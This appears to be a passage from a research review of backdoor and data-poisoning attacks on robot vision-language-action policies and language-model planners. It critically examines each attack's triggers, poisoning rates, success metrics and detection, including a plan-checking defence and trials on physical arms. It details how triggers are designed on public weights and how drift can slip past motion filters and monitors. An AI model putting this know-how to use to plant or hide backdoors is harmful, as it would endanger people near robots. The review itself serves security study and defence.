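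More poison did not steadily improve the mixed-data attack. For early closing on the Object suite, poisoned shares of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% gave success rates of 68.6%, 82.4%, 10.2%, 86.8% and 93.2%, respectively. Liu and colleagues conclude that success depends on how the changed actions are spread through the poisoned episodes as well as on the amount of poisoned data. But they list only one random seed, and the DropVLA results for word triggers show that a run can fail by chance. Repeating the 50% run a few times would help settle which explanation is right.

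The trigger phrases would be hard to spot. When the team asked Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, whether each of 148 triggered instructions had been maliciously modified, it flagged none. The exact wording also mattered little. For π0.5, replacing one word in each phrase with a synonym lowered success by at most 1.6 percentage points, averaged over the four suites.

### Small errors that add up

A wrong gripper command is abrupt, and someone looking through the recorded actions might notice it. In *SilentDrift*, a different team from DropVLA's (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tried to hide the wrong movement by spreading it over many steps.

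The attack relies on the fact that many policies output changes in position, not positions. If the gripper is at x and the policy outputs a change u, the next position is x + u. Suppose the poisoned policy adds a small error δ to each step of an action chunk with K steps. At the end of the chunk, the gripper is off course by

E = δ₀ + δ₁ + … + δ₍K−1₎

If a policy outputs changes in position, an error of one millimetre per step adds up to five centimetres after 50 steps, during which the robot receives no new image. If a policy outputs target positions, an error of one millimetre remains one millimetre. The SmolVLA policy that Bühler and Schutera trained outputs target positions, so this form of the attack would not transfer to it directly.

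The team placed a small mark on the images during the robot's final approach to an object and added a gradually increasing error to the recorded movements. They poisoned one episode per task, or 2% of the data, and tested π0 and a smaller policy called VLA-Adapter. With the mark present, task success fell by an average of 93.2% for VLA-Adapter and 92.7% for π0, relative to clean success rates of 95.3% and 92.4%. Both policies therefore completed about 6% to 7% of their tasks when the mark was in view.

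That score shows that the robot failed, but not that it drifted as the attacker intended. Unlike *BadVLA*'s formula, it also does not correct for any disruption the mark itself causes. A small mark probably does little harm by itself, but the experiment does not establish that.

Action chunks help the attack. When the robot received a new image after every step, attack success dropped to 56.1%, and lengthening the chunk to four steps raised it substantially. Xu, Shang and colleagues argue that frequent images let the policy correct the error. But 56.1% is still high if the attack relies on the robot not seeing its mistake. The policy making the correction also has the backdoor, so each new image prompts it to add the error again while the mark is in view. A separate check on the arm's position would not have that weakness.

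The poisoned data may be easier to notice than the team claims. They increased the error along a smooth curve and argue that a filter for jerky motion would miss it because the curve starts and ends with zero velocity and acceleration. That would be true if the curve described the gripper's position, but in their equations it scales the change in position at each step, so it describes speed. The added speed rises smoothly from zero but is greatest on the last poisoned step. If normal commands resume after that, the speed changes abruptly, and a filter could catch the change.

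They also say that human reviewers could not distinguish the movement from a normal one, but they support this with example images and give no detection rates. The stated drift is also larger than the distance between the gripper and the object when the mark appears, which is hard to reconcile with a barely visible near miss.

SilentDrift seems to need poisoned episodes in more of the tasks than DropVLA does. When the team halved the poisoning rate, some tasks had no poisoned episodes, and attack success fell considerably. In DropVLA, one or two poisoned episodes were enough for a suite of ten tasks. This is probably because "open" is the same command in every task, while a drift has to be combined with a different approach path each time.

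### A starting position as the trigger

In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the position of the arm's joints at the start of a task as the trigger, instead of a mark or a word. In 10% of the demonstrations, they substituted a slightly unusual starting pose and reversed the sign of every recorded action, so that a movement to the left became an equal movement to the right. This attack changes every movement rather than just one, but its purpose was only to make the robot fail.

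The team chose the pose with a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidates, keeps the best, and combines and varies them over many rounds. They scored each candidate on a surrogate model, a policy of their own that stood in for the victim's. A good pose had to plant the backdoor, leave normal performance intact and stay close to the usual starting position.

They tested five policies on four LIBERO suites. In 18 of the 20 combinations, the triggered robot failed 81.5% to 90.1% of the time, while clean success was between 80.8% and 89.5%. In the two exceptions, the robot failed slightly less often with the trigger than without it. On the Long suite, the poisoned ACT policy failed 51.7% of the time without the trigger and 45.7% with it. For Diffusion Policy, another small imitation-learning model, the figures were 53.9% and 43.2%. Counting every failure as a success for the attack gives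 attack success rates of 45.7% and 43.2%, which wrongly suggest a backdoor that works nearly half the time.

The other 18 results are too large to dismiss in this way, but they lack an important control, because Guo and colleagues do not report how often an unpoisoned policy fails from the trigger pose. A policy trained from one starting position may do worse from another, even without a backdoor. The search favoured small changes of pose, which makes this less worrying but doesn't rule it out.

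In its original form, OpenVLA receives an image and an instruction but no joint positions, so it could detect the unusual pose only from how the arm looked in the image. Yet its attack success rate was among the highest, at 85.6% to 90.1%. Unless the team added joint positions as an input, the trigger for this policy was visual and would lack the immunity to lighting and camera changes that is supposed to be the method's main advantage.

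That advantage could not have shown up in LIBERO, because lighting and viewpoint are controlled there. The team's versions of two attacks with visual triggers scored about as well as the attack triggered by the starting pose.

### Poison designed on a stand-in model

*ATAAT*'s data-only attack adds a visible trigger to the poisoned images, along with a faint pattern meant to stop clean training from cancelling the backdoor. Chen and colleagues report that, with 5% of the data poisoned, the triggered robot reached the attacker's chosen action in 83.5% of runs on the Spatial suite, 85.9% on Object and 84.7% on Long. Clean success rates were 88.8%, 90.1% and 89.4%, respectively. The faint pattern is needed only during training, so the robot needs to see only the visible trigger at run time.

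Rewording the instruction gave little protection. On the Spatial suite, attack success fell from 83.5% to 81.2% when the team substituted synonyms and to 79.4% when they restructured the whole sentence.

The attack depends much more on the public model used to compute the pattern. The default was CLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions. With SigLIP, a similar encoder that is itself part of OpenVLA, the attack succeeded 81.4% of the time. With two encoders trained only on ordinary vision tasks, the success rate fell to 22.7% and 14.2%. The attacker therefore needs to know roughly what kind of image encoder the victim's policy uses. This makes "black-box" a loose description of the attack, though the attacker can look up the encoder if the policy is open-weight.

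These comparisons also add to the doubts about Chen and colleagues' explanation that some policies stopped working altogether because clean and poisoned training conflicted. Patterns from the two poorly matched encoders failed to plant a reliable backdoor, but clean success stayed at 87% to 89%. If that conflict were enough to wreck a policy, we would expect at least some damage here.

### What each attacker needs besides data

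Most of these studies describe their attacker as black-box. That is fair for the training stage, because only *TrapVLA*'s main method requires access to the victim's training run. But someone or something must also present the trigger, and some of the studies assume a great deal of access at that point.

| Attack | Needed before or during training | Needed when the robot runs | What counts as success |
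|---|---|---|---|
| DropVLA, Xu and colleagues | Altered demonstrations | Edited images or instruction, timed by the object's height | Gripper opens within 0.05 seconds |
| SilentDrift, Xu, Shang and colleagues | Altered demonstrations | Edited images, timed by tracking the arm | Relative fall in task success |
| State Backdoor, Guo and colleagues | Altered demonstrations and a surrogate policy | Control of the arm's starting position | Any task failure |
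| ATAAT, data-only version, Chen and colleagues | Altered demonstrations and a similar image encoder | A visible trigger | The attacker's chosen action |
| TrapVLA, mixed data only, Liu and colleagues | Triggered demonstrations, probably in large numbers | A phrase in the instruction | Gripper closes or opens at the chosen place |
| TrapVLA, main method, Liu and colleagues | Control of the training loss | A phrase in the instruction | Gripper closes or opens at the chosen place |

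In SilentDrift, the attacker tracks the distance between the gripper and the object during the task and inserts the mark into the camera images at the right moment. This requires access to the robot while it is working, as well as the ability to contribute data.

Guo and colleagues imagine a maintenance technician who changes the robot's starting pose during routine calibration. This is plausible, but a technician with that much access, like someone who can edit the camera feed, could do harm without a backdoor. The backdoor mainly makes the attack easier to conceal.

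The π0.5 results are more troubling than they might seem given how much poisoned data the attack needs, because a trigger phrase in the instruction requires the least access.

### Timing, missed triggers and familiar scenes

A simulator tracks the exact position of every object, so researchers can present a trigger at precisely the right moment, which a person holding a sticker cannot do. How much the timing matters depends on the attack. Xu, Shang and colleagues found that showing their mark earlier, or even throughout the task, worked about as well as showing it during the final approach. Showing it very late did not work, because too little of the movement remained for the error to build up. In DropVLA's poisoned examples, the dot appeared only while the gripper was closed. If a real sticker were in view from the beginning, the gripper might fail to close, or the dot might have no effect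 until the robot picked something up.

Success rates can also leave out the runs in which the trigger never appeared. If a robot lifts the object in only half of its attempts, and the backdoor works in 96% of those, the attack succeeds in 48% of all attempts. The difference is small on the Spatial suite, where the policy nearly always lifts the bowl, but it could be large for a less reliable robot. Scores that count any failure as a successful attack make the attack look better when the robot is unreliable.

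The results also depend on the policy. DropVLA's simulation results and all of ATAAT's benchmark results come from OpenVLA, and SilentDrift adds only π0 and VLA-Adapter. Generalising from so few policies is risky. TrapVLA used the same kind of data with OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, and early opening succeeded in 0.2% of runs with one and 95.8% with the other. ACT, the policy that people upload most often, appears only in State Backdoor, which has the least informative measure of success.

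Finally, the robots were mostly tested on scenes from the same suite as their training data. DropVLA's transfer to the Goal suite is an exception, but the simulated world, the robot arm and the dot's position in the image stayed the same. The attack collapsed when the dot moved to the centre of the image, which suggests that a different camera position could disrupt it more than a different task does.

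## Experiments that redirect the robot to a different task

An attacker can make a robot drop an object with one wrong command, but making it pick up a different object and put it somewhere else takes a hundred or more suitable commands in a row, most of which depend on what the cameras show at the time. Researchers have tried this in simulation, with success rates from under 3% to 100%. The rates vary partly because the teams poisoned different amounts of data, chose tasks of different difficulty and gave the attacker different degrees of control over training.

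### Why finishing a task is harder than spoiling one

Robot policies work in a closed loop, where each movement changes what the cameras show, so a small error affects every later prediction. If the gripper closes two centimetres to one side of the object the attacker chose, the policy has to recover from a position that a few poisoned demonstrations probably didn't include.

In experiments with 1% poisoning, Huang and colleagues divided the attacker's task into five stages. On the Spatial suite, the gripper had to come within 8 centimetres of the attacker's object, grasp it with both fingers, lift it at least 5 centimetres, release it, and leave it almost motionless near the middle of a plate for 12 consecutive steps. A run counted as a success only if the robot completed every stage in order, whereas an attacker who only wants the robot to fail needs just one stage of the instructed task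 to go wrong.

### An object that is both trigger and target

*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who can only tamper with the training data and knows nothing about the model. The attack, GoBA, uses an ordinary object as the trigger. People steered the simulated arm by hand to record 12 poisoned demonstrations for each LIBERO task. Each scene contained one extra object, and the operator ignored the instruction, picked up that object and put it down in a fixed place. The instruction stayed the same, so the recordings contained no suspicious words.

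In the main experiment, the attacker's task was to move a box with a toxic-material label to the right-hand side of the work surface, and poisoned demonstrations made up 10% of the data. On average across the four suites, π0 completed this task in 97.0% of runs with the trigger and OpenVLA in 58.4%. Success in runs without the trigger hardly changed for π0 and rose by 1 to 5 percentage points for OpenVLA.

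OpenVLA seldom ignored the box. In 33% to 41% of runs, depending on the suite, it touched the box or picked it up but did not complete the attacker's task. BadVLA's formula, which gives credit for any disruption, gives the same runs an average score of 99.6%. That score alone would make the attack look almost perfect, although the robot did what the attacker wanted only slightly more than half the time.

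A successful GoBA run may also be hard to notice. *TMT* (2026), which proposes a way to detect backdoors while the robot is running, describes the robot's handling of the toxic box as "locally coherent", so a monitor that checks for erratic movement may miss it.

GoBA has an advantage because its trigger is also the object the robot has to pick up, so the trigger's position marks where the robot has to go. Zhou and colleagues varied this with OpenVLA on the Object suite, using a packet of cookies as the trigger. The robot succeeded in 62.3% of runs when it had to put the packet in a new place, and in 60.1% when it had to put the packet in the usual basket. When it had to move the originally instructed object to the new place, so that the packet was only a cue, success fell to 49.3%, and the robot touched nothing in 29.6% of runs.

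The robot's skill also limits the attack. When the trigger was a knife, which the human operators had found hard to grasp, the robot tried and failed in 59.0% of runs and succeeded in only 25.6%. Plain white packaging on the cookies raised success from 62.3% to 77.3%.

Changing the packet's size after training usually disabled the backdoor, but a packet with a tenth of the original height, width and depth worked about as well as the full-sized one if the training data also showed it at that size. An attacker who uses a mass-produced item can easily match the size, but identical items nearby can interfere. Success fell to 27.2% when the scene held three packets, two of them close together. In some of these runs, the robot picked up the right packet and then stopped moving. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a second packet near the first one's starting position made the policy respond as if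 it had not yet picked anything up.

With smaller shares of the demonstrations poisoned (10%, 2% and 1%), the robot completed the attacker's task in 84.9%, 66.5% and 22.9% of runs, respectively. The 84.9% figure is well above OpenVLA's result in the main experiment, so the setup must have differed, and the trend is more informative than the exact levels. At 2%, every task had one poisoned demonstration. At 1%, only half the tasks had one, and the backdoor worked only there, which implies a success rate of about 46% in those tasks. DropVLA, by comparison, needed only one or two poisoned episodes for a whole suite. For redirection, a contributor may need at least one poisoned demonstration of each task they want to hijack.

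### An object and a phrase together

BackdoorVLA, the attack introduced with the *AttackVLA* benchmark, uses an object in the scene and a phrase in the instruction together as its trigger. Its designers poisoned 4% of the demonstrations. They picked the attacker's task at random from the demonstrations in the same LIBERO suite, rather than using one simple task throughout. They tested the attack on OpenVLA, SpatialVLA (which adds information about three-dimensional position) and π0-fast, a version of π0 that outputs its actions as tokens.

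The table shows how often the triggered robot completed the attacker's task in each team's own experiments, in percent.

| Suite | GoBA, π0 | GoBA, OpenVLA | BackdoorVLA, OpenVLA | BackdoorVLA, SpatialVLA | BackdoorVLA, π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 98.1 | 63.1 | 100.0 | 87.8 | 56.7 |
| Spatial | 95.1 | 57.9 | 90.0 | 53.3 | 82.2 |
| Goal | 97.0 | 53.0 | 92.2 | 44.4 | 10.0 |
| Long | 97.9 | 59.6 | 19.2 | 21.0 | 44.0 |
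| Average | 97.0 | 58.4 | 75.4 | 51.6 | 48.2 |

BackdoorVLA's average over all three policies is 58.4%, which happens to match GoBA's average on OpenVLA.

GoBA does about as well on the Long suite as on the others, while BackdoorVLA mostly does much worse there. The choice of target probably explains much of this difference. GoBA's target is the same short pick-and-place movement in every suite, but BackdoorVLA takes its targets from each suite, and tasks in the Long suite combine several actions.

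A low success rate on the attacker's task can also mean that the policy performs poorly in general. On the Long suite, the poisoned SpatialVLA completed the attacker's task in 21.0% of triggered runs and its own task in 19.0% of clean runs, so the backdoor worked about as well as the policy's normal behaviour. By contrast, OpenVLA completed 76.6% of its normal tasks on that suite but only 19.2% of the attacker's. *AttackVLA* attributes this gap to the variety of the suite, which a few poisoned demonstrations cannot cover. Raising the poisoning rate to 10% increased OpenVLA's success rate on the attacker's task to 49.4%, which fits that explanation.

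A higher poisoning rate did not always make the attack more successful. On the Object suite, OpenVLA's success rate was 92.0% at 2% poisoning, 100% at 4% and 84.9% at 10%. For π0-fast on the Spatial suite, the success rates at those same levels were 44.4%, 82.2% and 41.1%. These swings suggest that results vary a good deal between training runs. The team also gives two averages for π0-fast at 4% poisoning, 48.2% in the main results and 43.2% in the comparison of poisoning rates, without explaining the difference.

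On average, the phrase worked better alone (66.7%) than together with the object (58.4%), and the object alone did worst (46.2%). Xu and colleagues found the reverse when they tried to open the gripper with very little poisoned data. One plausible explanation is that the most effective trigger is the kind of input the policy already uses to choose between tasks. Every task in the Goal suite uses the same objects in the same arrangement, so only the instruction distinguishes one task from another. On that suite, the phrase alone worked in 100% of OpenVLA runs and the object alone in 5.3%. The pattern was much weaker for SpatialVLA, though, and neither trigger did well with π0-fast.

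These results may slightly overstate what an attacker who only contributes data could achieve. Attack success rose and then fell as training continued, and the team chose how long to train each policy partly to suit the attack, whereas a data contributor can't choose when the victim stops training.

### The same attacks at 1% poisoning

Huang and colleagues compared GoBA and BackdoorVLA with their own attack at a poisoning rate of 1%. They used four policies and all four LIBERO suites, with 500 triggered runs for each combination. In most suites the attacker wanted the robot to put a particular object on a plate or in a basket. In their own attack, the attacker controlled the training, while GoBA and BackdoorVLA used ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of clean and poisoned data.

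Each cell gives the percentage of triggered runs in which the robot failed its instructed task, followed by the percentage in which it completed the attacker's task. The first column of results shows how often an unpoisoned policy failed with the same trigger present.

| Policy | Unpoisoned: failed | GoBA: failed / completed target | BackdoorVLA: failed / completed target | Huang and colleagues: failed / completed target |
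|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 32.3 | 94.2 / 7.7 | 93.7 / 10.6 | 98.8 / 75.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.8 | 79.5 / 17.2 | 70.3 / 16.8 | 94.7 / 79.0 |
| π0 | 8.7 | 73.3 / 13.3 | 74.8 / 17.9 | 91.1 / 78.3 |
| π0.5 | 5.9 | 73.9 / 13.9 | 72.3 / 16.6 | 89.1 / 80.3 |

With so few demonstrations, a contributor using either of the two older attacks could still make the robot fail most of its tasks, but usually could not make it complete the attacker's task. With OpenVLA-OFT on the Goal suite, GoBA made the robot fail 94.2% of its own tasks and complete the attacker's in 35.6% of runs. With OpenVLA on the Spatial suite, the figures were 95.8% and 3.2%.

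Even the failure rates should be compared with performance without the trigger. On the Long suite, GoBA's version of OpenVLA-OFT failed 43.4% of its tasks with the trigger and 41.8% without it, so the trigger made almost no difference. The policy was unreliable, and anyone who tested it before use would probably have noticed.

Huang and colleagues adapted the rival attacks themselves, and researchers have more reason to tune their own method than someone else's. They gave every attack the same base trigger object and target demonstrations, which is fair in one respect but replaces the original designers' choices. Leaving an object standing on a plate is also a stricter test than putting it down on one side of a table. With OpenVLA-OFT, the rival attacks started from OpenVLA's base weights with newly initialised components for producing actions, while Huang and colleagues started their own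 from a checkpoint already trained on clean data. The rival versions completed about 81% of their normal tasks, compared with a published 97.1% for a clean policy. Incomplete training, rather than the attack, may explain some of that gap and some of the failure to reach the attacker's target.

GoBA's collapse at 1% has independent support, because Zhou and colleagues saw their own attack fall to 22.9% at that rate. BackdoorVLA's result has no such check, because its original experiments went no lower than 2%. At that rate it averaged 61.1% on OpenVLA, far above the 10.6% that Huang and colleagues report at 1%. Limited task coverage may account for part of the drop, since the five poisoned demonstrations on the Spatial suite came from only five of the ten tasks. It is unclear how much of the rest comes from the adaptation.

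### What an attacker can gain from public weights

Huang and colleagues' attack has two parts, only one of which requires control of the training. First, they redesign the trigger object using a frozen copy of the policy. They render the object into the poisoned images and calculate how small changes to its surface pattern, size and position would affect the policy's response. The calculation uses the policy's attention, which is the weight it gives to each part of its input. They adjust the trigger object so that the policy attends more to it, attends less to the instructed object and the words naming that object, and predicts movements closer to those the attacker wants.

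The second part changes the training by using separate adapters for clean and poisoned examples, then merging them into one model. The team tested the two parts separately with OpenVLA-OFT on the Spatial suite, again with 1% of the data poisoned.

| Trigger object | Training | Clean success | Target success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Attacker's special training | 95.2% | 20.4% |
| Redesigned | One shared adapter | 89.2% | 68.8% |
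| Redesigned | Attacker's special training | 95.2% | 86.4% |

Controlling the training achieved little without a good trigger, and an attacker can design the trigger on a private copy of any open-weight policy without access to the victim's training run. The 68.8% is therefore the best available estimate of what an attacker could achieve by studying public weights and then contributing five demonstrations. It also makes the low scores of GoBA and BackdoorVLA at 1% less reassuring, since neither attack tailors its trigger to the model.

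But the estimate may well be too high. The frozen policy appears to be the one the team then attacked, already trained on the clean versions of the tasks. A real contributor would have the base weights and could fine-tune a copy on similar data, but would not have the victim's exact starting point. The shared-adapter test may also have kept the extra attention terms that the team adds to the loss for poisoned examples, and a contributor cannot make others train with those terms.

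Whether a trigger designed on one checkpoint still works on another is the most important thing left untested. There is some reason for doubt, because the faint image pattern in the ATAAT attack mostly stopped working when the stand-in model had a very different kind of image encoder. An object's shape and colour may carry over better than a faint pattern, but no one has shown that for these triggers. Huang and colleagues also leave new environments and object arrangements unexplored, and they tested the shared-adapter version with only one policy and one suite. (They did try their full attack on a physical arm, with lower success than in simulation.)

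Under shared training, the redesigned object also lowered clean success to 89.2%, compared with a published 97.6% for the unpoisoned policy. A developer with a good baseline might notice the difference.

An attacker who controls the fine-tuning does not always do better than one who only poisons the data. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on the Spatial suite, the robot reached the attacker's chosen action in 72.5% of runs when the attacker controlled the fine-tuning and in 83.5% when the attacker could only poison the data. The two versions use different methods, and reaching the chosen action is less demanding than completing a whole task. Still, scores from attackers who control the training are not a reliable upper limit on what poisoned data can do.

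### Language models that write the robot's plan

Many robots split the work that a VLA model does in one step among separate components. A language model writes a plan in words, a vision model finds the named objects in the camera image, and conventional control code moves the arm. An attacker can redirect such a robot by changing a few words of the plan, which the robot then carries out using its normal skills.

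In *TrojanRobot*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) redirected physical robot arms to a different task before GoBA or BackdoorVLA was published. They inserted an extra vision-language model between the planner and the component that locates objects. When a compact disc was in view, the extra model swapped the objects' roles, so a robot told to put rubbish in a bin would try to put the bin in the rubbish. In a later version, they replaced this specially trained model with a general-purpose one that followed a hidden prompt.

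In TrojanRobot, Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker, such as a dishonest service provider, who can add a component to the system. Such an attacker could swap two object names with a few lines of ordinary code. TrojanRobot is an early example of redirection on real hardware, but it provides little evidence about poisoned demonstrations because of this level of access and because none of the robot's own training data was poisoned.

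*BEAT* (2025) puts the backdoor in the model that chooses the robot's steps. When a trigger object appears, a vision-language agent abandons its task and follows an attacker's multi-step plan, with success rates of up to 80%. The attack adds a second training stage that explicitly teaches the model to behave differently with and without the trigger. When backdoor data was limited, this stage improved activation accuracy by up to 39% over ordinary fine-tuning, so an attacker who could only supply data would probably have done considerably worse.

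The highest success rates come from a language-only planner. Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), in *MuTRAP*, studied robots that send their requests to a large language model on a central server. The owner does not retrain the large model. Instead, each robot has a soft prompt, a short series of learned vectors that goes in front of the request and adapts the model to a particular domain. If F is the frozen language model, P the soft prompt and x the task, the robot's plan is

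y = F(P ⊕ x)

where ⊕ means joining the inputs end to end. MuTRAP poisons only P. Adding a trigger word τ to the request gives F(P ⊕ x ⊕ τ), and the poisoned soft prompt makes the model write the attacker's plan instead.

The Binghamton University team tested seven language models, from GPT2-Large to versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek with seven or eight billion parameters. They trained the models on 5,000 examples of household tasks and used two triggers in most experiments, with a poisoning rate of 10%. Attack success rates were between 97.3% and 100%. When they gave each trigger its own harmful plan, the success rate was 99.1% for both plans.

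The scoring gives partial credit. If the attacker's plan is to find a knife, pick it up and cut someone's hand, a response containing only the first two steps scores 67%, even though those steps also belong in a recipe. Partial credit has little effect on the result here, because an average of 97.3% for a three-step plan means that at least 92% of the responses contained every step.

The planner and VLA scores measure different things, so they don't show that planners are much easier to redirect. The planner has to produce the same few lines of text whatever the task, and it writes them all at once, without any new observations. This is more like opening a gripper on cue than moving an unfamiliar object through five stages. Whether the robot could carry out the plan is a separate question. Al Nahian and colleagues showed a physical arm picking up a toy knife and using it on a toy hand, but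 this was a demonstration, not a measured success rate.

Their main test of normal behaviour has a similar limitation, because it checks only that the plan contains no harmful steps, not that it works. They also used a household simulator to run plans from five of the models for six ordinary tasks. Average success was two to seven percentage points higher after the attack, but individual tasks changed much more. With Llama-2-7B, success at working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. A developer who tested only one task could easily get the wrong impression.

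MuTRAP also supports more triggers, so an attacker could switch to another word if someone discovered the first. The team optimises these words using the language model's gradients to find tokens that readily lead to the harmful plan. They compared the optimised words with a mixture of random words and triggers from earlier research, using GPT2-Large and a poisoning rate of 1%.

| Triggers | Attack success of the worst trigger | How often a non-trigger word set off the attack |
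|---|---|---|
| 10 ordinary | 86.7% | 71.6% |
| 10 optimised | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| 20 ordinary | 84.7% | 40.3% |
| 20 optimised | 98.1% | 1.6% |

With ordinary triggers, the planner often treated any unexpected word as a signal to cause harm. Someone would probably notice such a backdoor before the attacker could use it. The team made this comparison only with 10 and 20 triggers, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if a contributor planted just one.

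Al Nahian and colleagues say that their attacker might supply a dataset or have access to the tuning process. In their detailed description, the attacker can reach the model's architecture and weights during training as well as the data, so the main results are best read as evidence about an attacker who controls training. If the server runs an open-weight model, an outsider could optimise the words on a private copy and then contribute poisoned examples, but the experiments do not show how well that would work.

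### Checking a plan before the robot acts

A defender can inspect a written plan for danger. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, asks a second language model whether a plan is dangerous. It compares a single reading of the whole plan with a method that removes irrelevant objects from the scene description, records what has changed, and judges each action in turn. The step-by-step method should help when the harm builds up gradually, for instance when a robot pours detergent into a glass and, several steps later, empties the glass into a coffee maker.

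They tested it on 750 ordinary household plans and on harmful versions made by inserting 91 hand-written dangerous behaviours into such plans. The harmful steps came one after another in the easiest cases and had at least five harmless steps between them in the hardest.

Six language models were each tested as the judge. When given the whole plan at once, at least 90% of the plans each model flagged were harmful. The models differed much more in the share of harmful plans they caught. Grok-3-mini caught 95.5% and GPT-4o-mini 94.0%, but Mixtral-8x22B caught 53.2% and Phi-4 50.7%. All six are well behind current models, so a developer could probably do better today.

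The step-by-step method helped the weaker judges find more harmful plans but made the stronger ones flag too many harmless plans. With Grok-3-mini, the proportion of flagged plans that were harmful fell from 92.9% to 68.9%, while it caught about the same proportion of harmful plans. Its false alarms included plans for a robot to walk towards a bin or throw away clean towels. False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real home than in this test, because nearly all the plans in a home would be harmless.

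Altaweel and colleagues did not run PROTEA on plans from a MuTRAP planner. PROTEA would probably catch the knife example, where the harmful steps are obvious and close together. A careful attacker could choose something less conspicuous, such as throwing away a phone or a set of keys, and the judges found the loss of important items the hardest kind of harm to recognise. PROTEA also needs a trustworthy language model, an accurate description of the room and a plan in words. OpenVLA and π0 produce movements directly from images, so they have no written plan to check.

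## Trials on physical robots

Researchers have tried only some of these attacks on real hardware. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks to AI-controlled robots, lists GoBA and SilentDrift as tested only in the LIBERO simulator, while TrojanRobot and BackdoorVLA also ran on physical arms. It also lists DropVLA as simulation-only, but the February 2026 version of the DropVLA paper includes a trial on a Franka arm. Most of the physical trials are small, and the attackers in them have very different capabilities.

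### A trigger word and a Lego brick

Bühler and Schutera ran the trial that most resembles a hobbyist's project. Their SO-101 arm had to find a blue Lego brick lying anywhere within reach and put it on a black square. One camera was about 60 centimetres above the bench and another was on the arm's wrist. A run succeeded if the brick reached the square within 30 seconds.

The attack was meant to disable the robot. Each poisoned episode paired an odd word at the start of the instruction with one fixed joint position, so that the arm would go to that position and stay there whenever it received the word. The team first trained SmolVLA on the 320 clean episodes for 100,000 steps. They then trained three copies of this model for another 40,000 steps each, with zero, one or three poisoned episodes added to the clean ones.

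Each model then attempted the task 120 times, making 360 runs in all. The team used three wordings of the instruction and ran each one ten times without the trigger word, then ten times each with the word at the front, in the middle and at the end.

| Poisoned episodes added | Success without the word (30 runs) | Success with the word (90 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
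| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

One poisoned episode and three seem to have caused different kinds of failure. The team also ran each model on 80 clean recordings that it had not seen in training, and measured the error in its predicted joint angles. They rescaled this error to a score from 0, the worst result in any condition, to 1, the best. Without the trigger word, every model scored about 0.94. With the trigger word, the model trained on three poisoned episodes averaged 0.17, which is consistent with the robot having learned to go to the fixed position. It scored 0.05 with the word at the front of the sentence, as in training, and 0.27 with the word at the end, so the behaviour carried over to new positions in the sentence, but less completely.

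The model trained on one poisoned episode still scored 0.94 with the word present. It had not learned the fixed position, and the arm moved in roughly the right way but usually failed to place the brick. The score is too coarse to show why, because the frozen model's errors stretch the scale so far that an error big enough to miss a Lego brick might barely change the score.

### How far to trust the SmolVLA result

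The odd trigger word alone cut the unpoisoned model's success from about 50% to 27.8%, so the single poisoned episode can account only for the further fall to 6.7%. BadVLA's formula, which corrects for the disruption a trigger causes by itself, gives an attack success rate of 76% for one poisoned episode and 100% for three.

The fall from 27.8% to 6.7% is a fall from 25 successes in 90 runs to six. Chance variation between individual runs is unlikely to explain that, but chance differences in training might, because Bühler and Schutera trained only one model per condition. In DropVLA's simulations, a backdoor triggered by a word worked after some training runs but failed after others that differed only in random seed. By chance, the model trained with one poisoned episode may have been worse at handling unfamiliar words. This explanation is much less plausible for the model trained with three,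 since its predictions moved towards the position that the poisoned episodes taught.

The team did not try a different odd word either. Their model may have learned to freeze at any unfamiliar word, as a robot planner with ordinary triggers often did in the MuTRAP experiments. The order of training may also have helped the attack. The model had already learned the brick task before training on the poisoned data began, so the clean examples were probably producing only small gradients by then. A developer who trains on mixed data from the start might get a weaker backdoor.

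The finding that normal performance survived rests on 30 runs per model, and a confidence interval shows how little 30 runs can establish. For a success rate p̂ in n runs, the 95% Wilson interval is

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z = 1.96. If a model succeeds in 15 of 30 runs, p̂ is 0.5 and the top line comes to 0.564 ± 0.190. Dividing by 1.128 gives 0.50 ± 0.17, or 33% to 67%. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, which is generous when they share three wordings and one model. Poisoning could therefore have lowered normal success by ten points or more without this test revealing it. A baseline of 50% makes such a drop harder to notice, because the owner of this robot already expects it to fail half the time.

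In Bühler and Schutera's study, three altered recordings out of 323 were enough to stop a real robot on command. They present the study as proof that the attack is possible, and note that it covers one task, one trigger word, one policy and one type of arm.

### Dropping an object on a Franka arm

After testing DropVLA in simulation, Xu and colleagues tried it on a Franka arm with seven joints. They poisoned 4% of the demonstrations, used a small blue cube as the trigger and switched from OpenVLA to π0-fast. The attack succeeded in 20% of 200 trials, compared with nearly 100% in simulation.

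They explain the gap by the backdoor's sensitivity to the trigger's position in the image, which they had already seen in simulation. The cube stayed in one place on the table, but it shifted in the image as the robot moved and the camera's viewpoint changed. In a simple pinhole camera, moving the camera sideways by a distance d shifts an object at depth Z by

f·d/Z

pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 600 pixels and a cube half a metre away, a sideways movement of 10 centimetres shifts the cube by 120 pixels, nearly a fifth of the width of a 640-pixel image.

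The explanation is plausible, but the physical trial does not test it. Testing it would require comparing results with a fixed camera, or with the cube in different places. If the poisoned images showed a real cube filmed from a moving viewpoint, training would already have included many of these shifts. The change of policy is probably not the main cause, because *AttackVLA* reports an average success rate of 94% for the same attack on π0-fast in simulation with a visual trigger. Timing is another possible cause, since a cube on the table can come into view before the robot has picked anything up.

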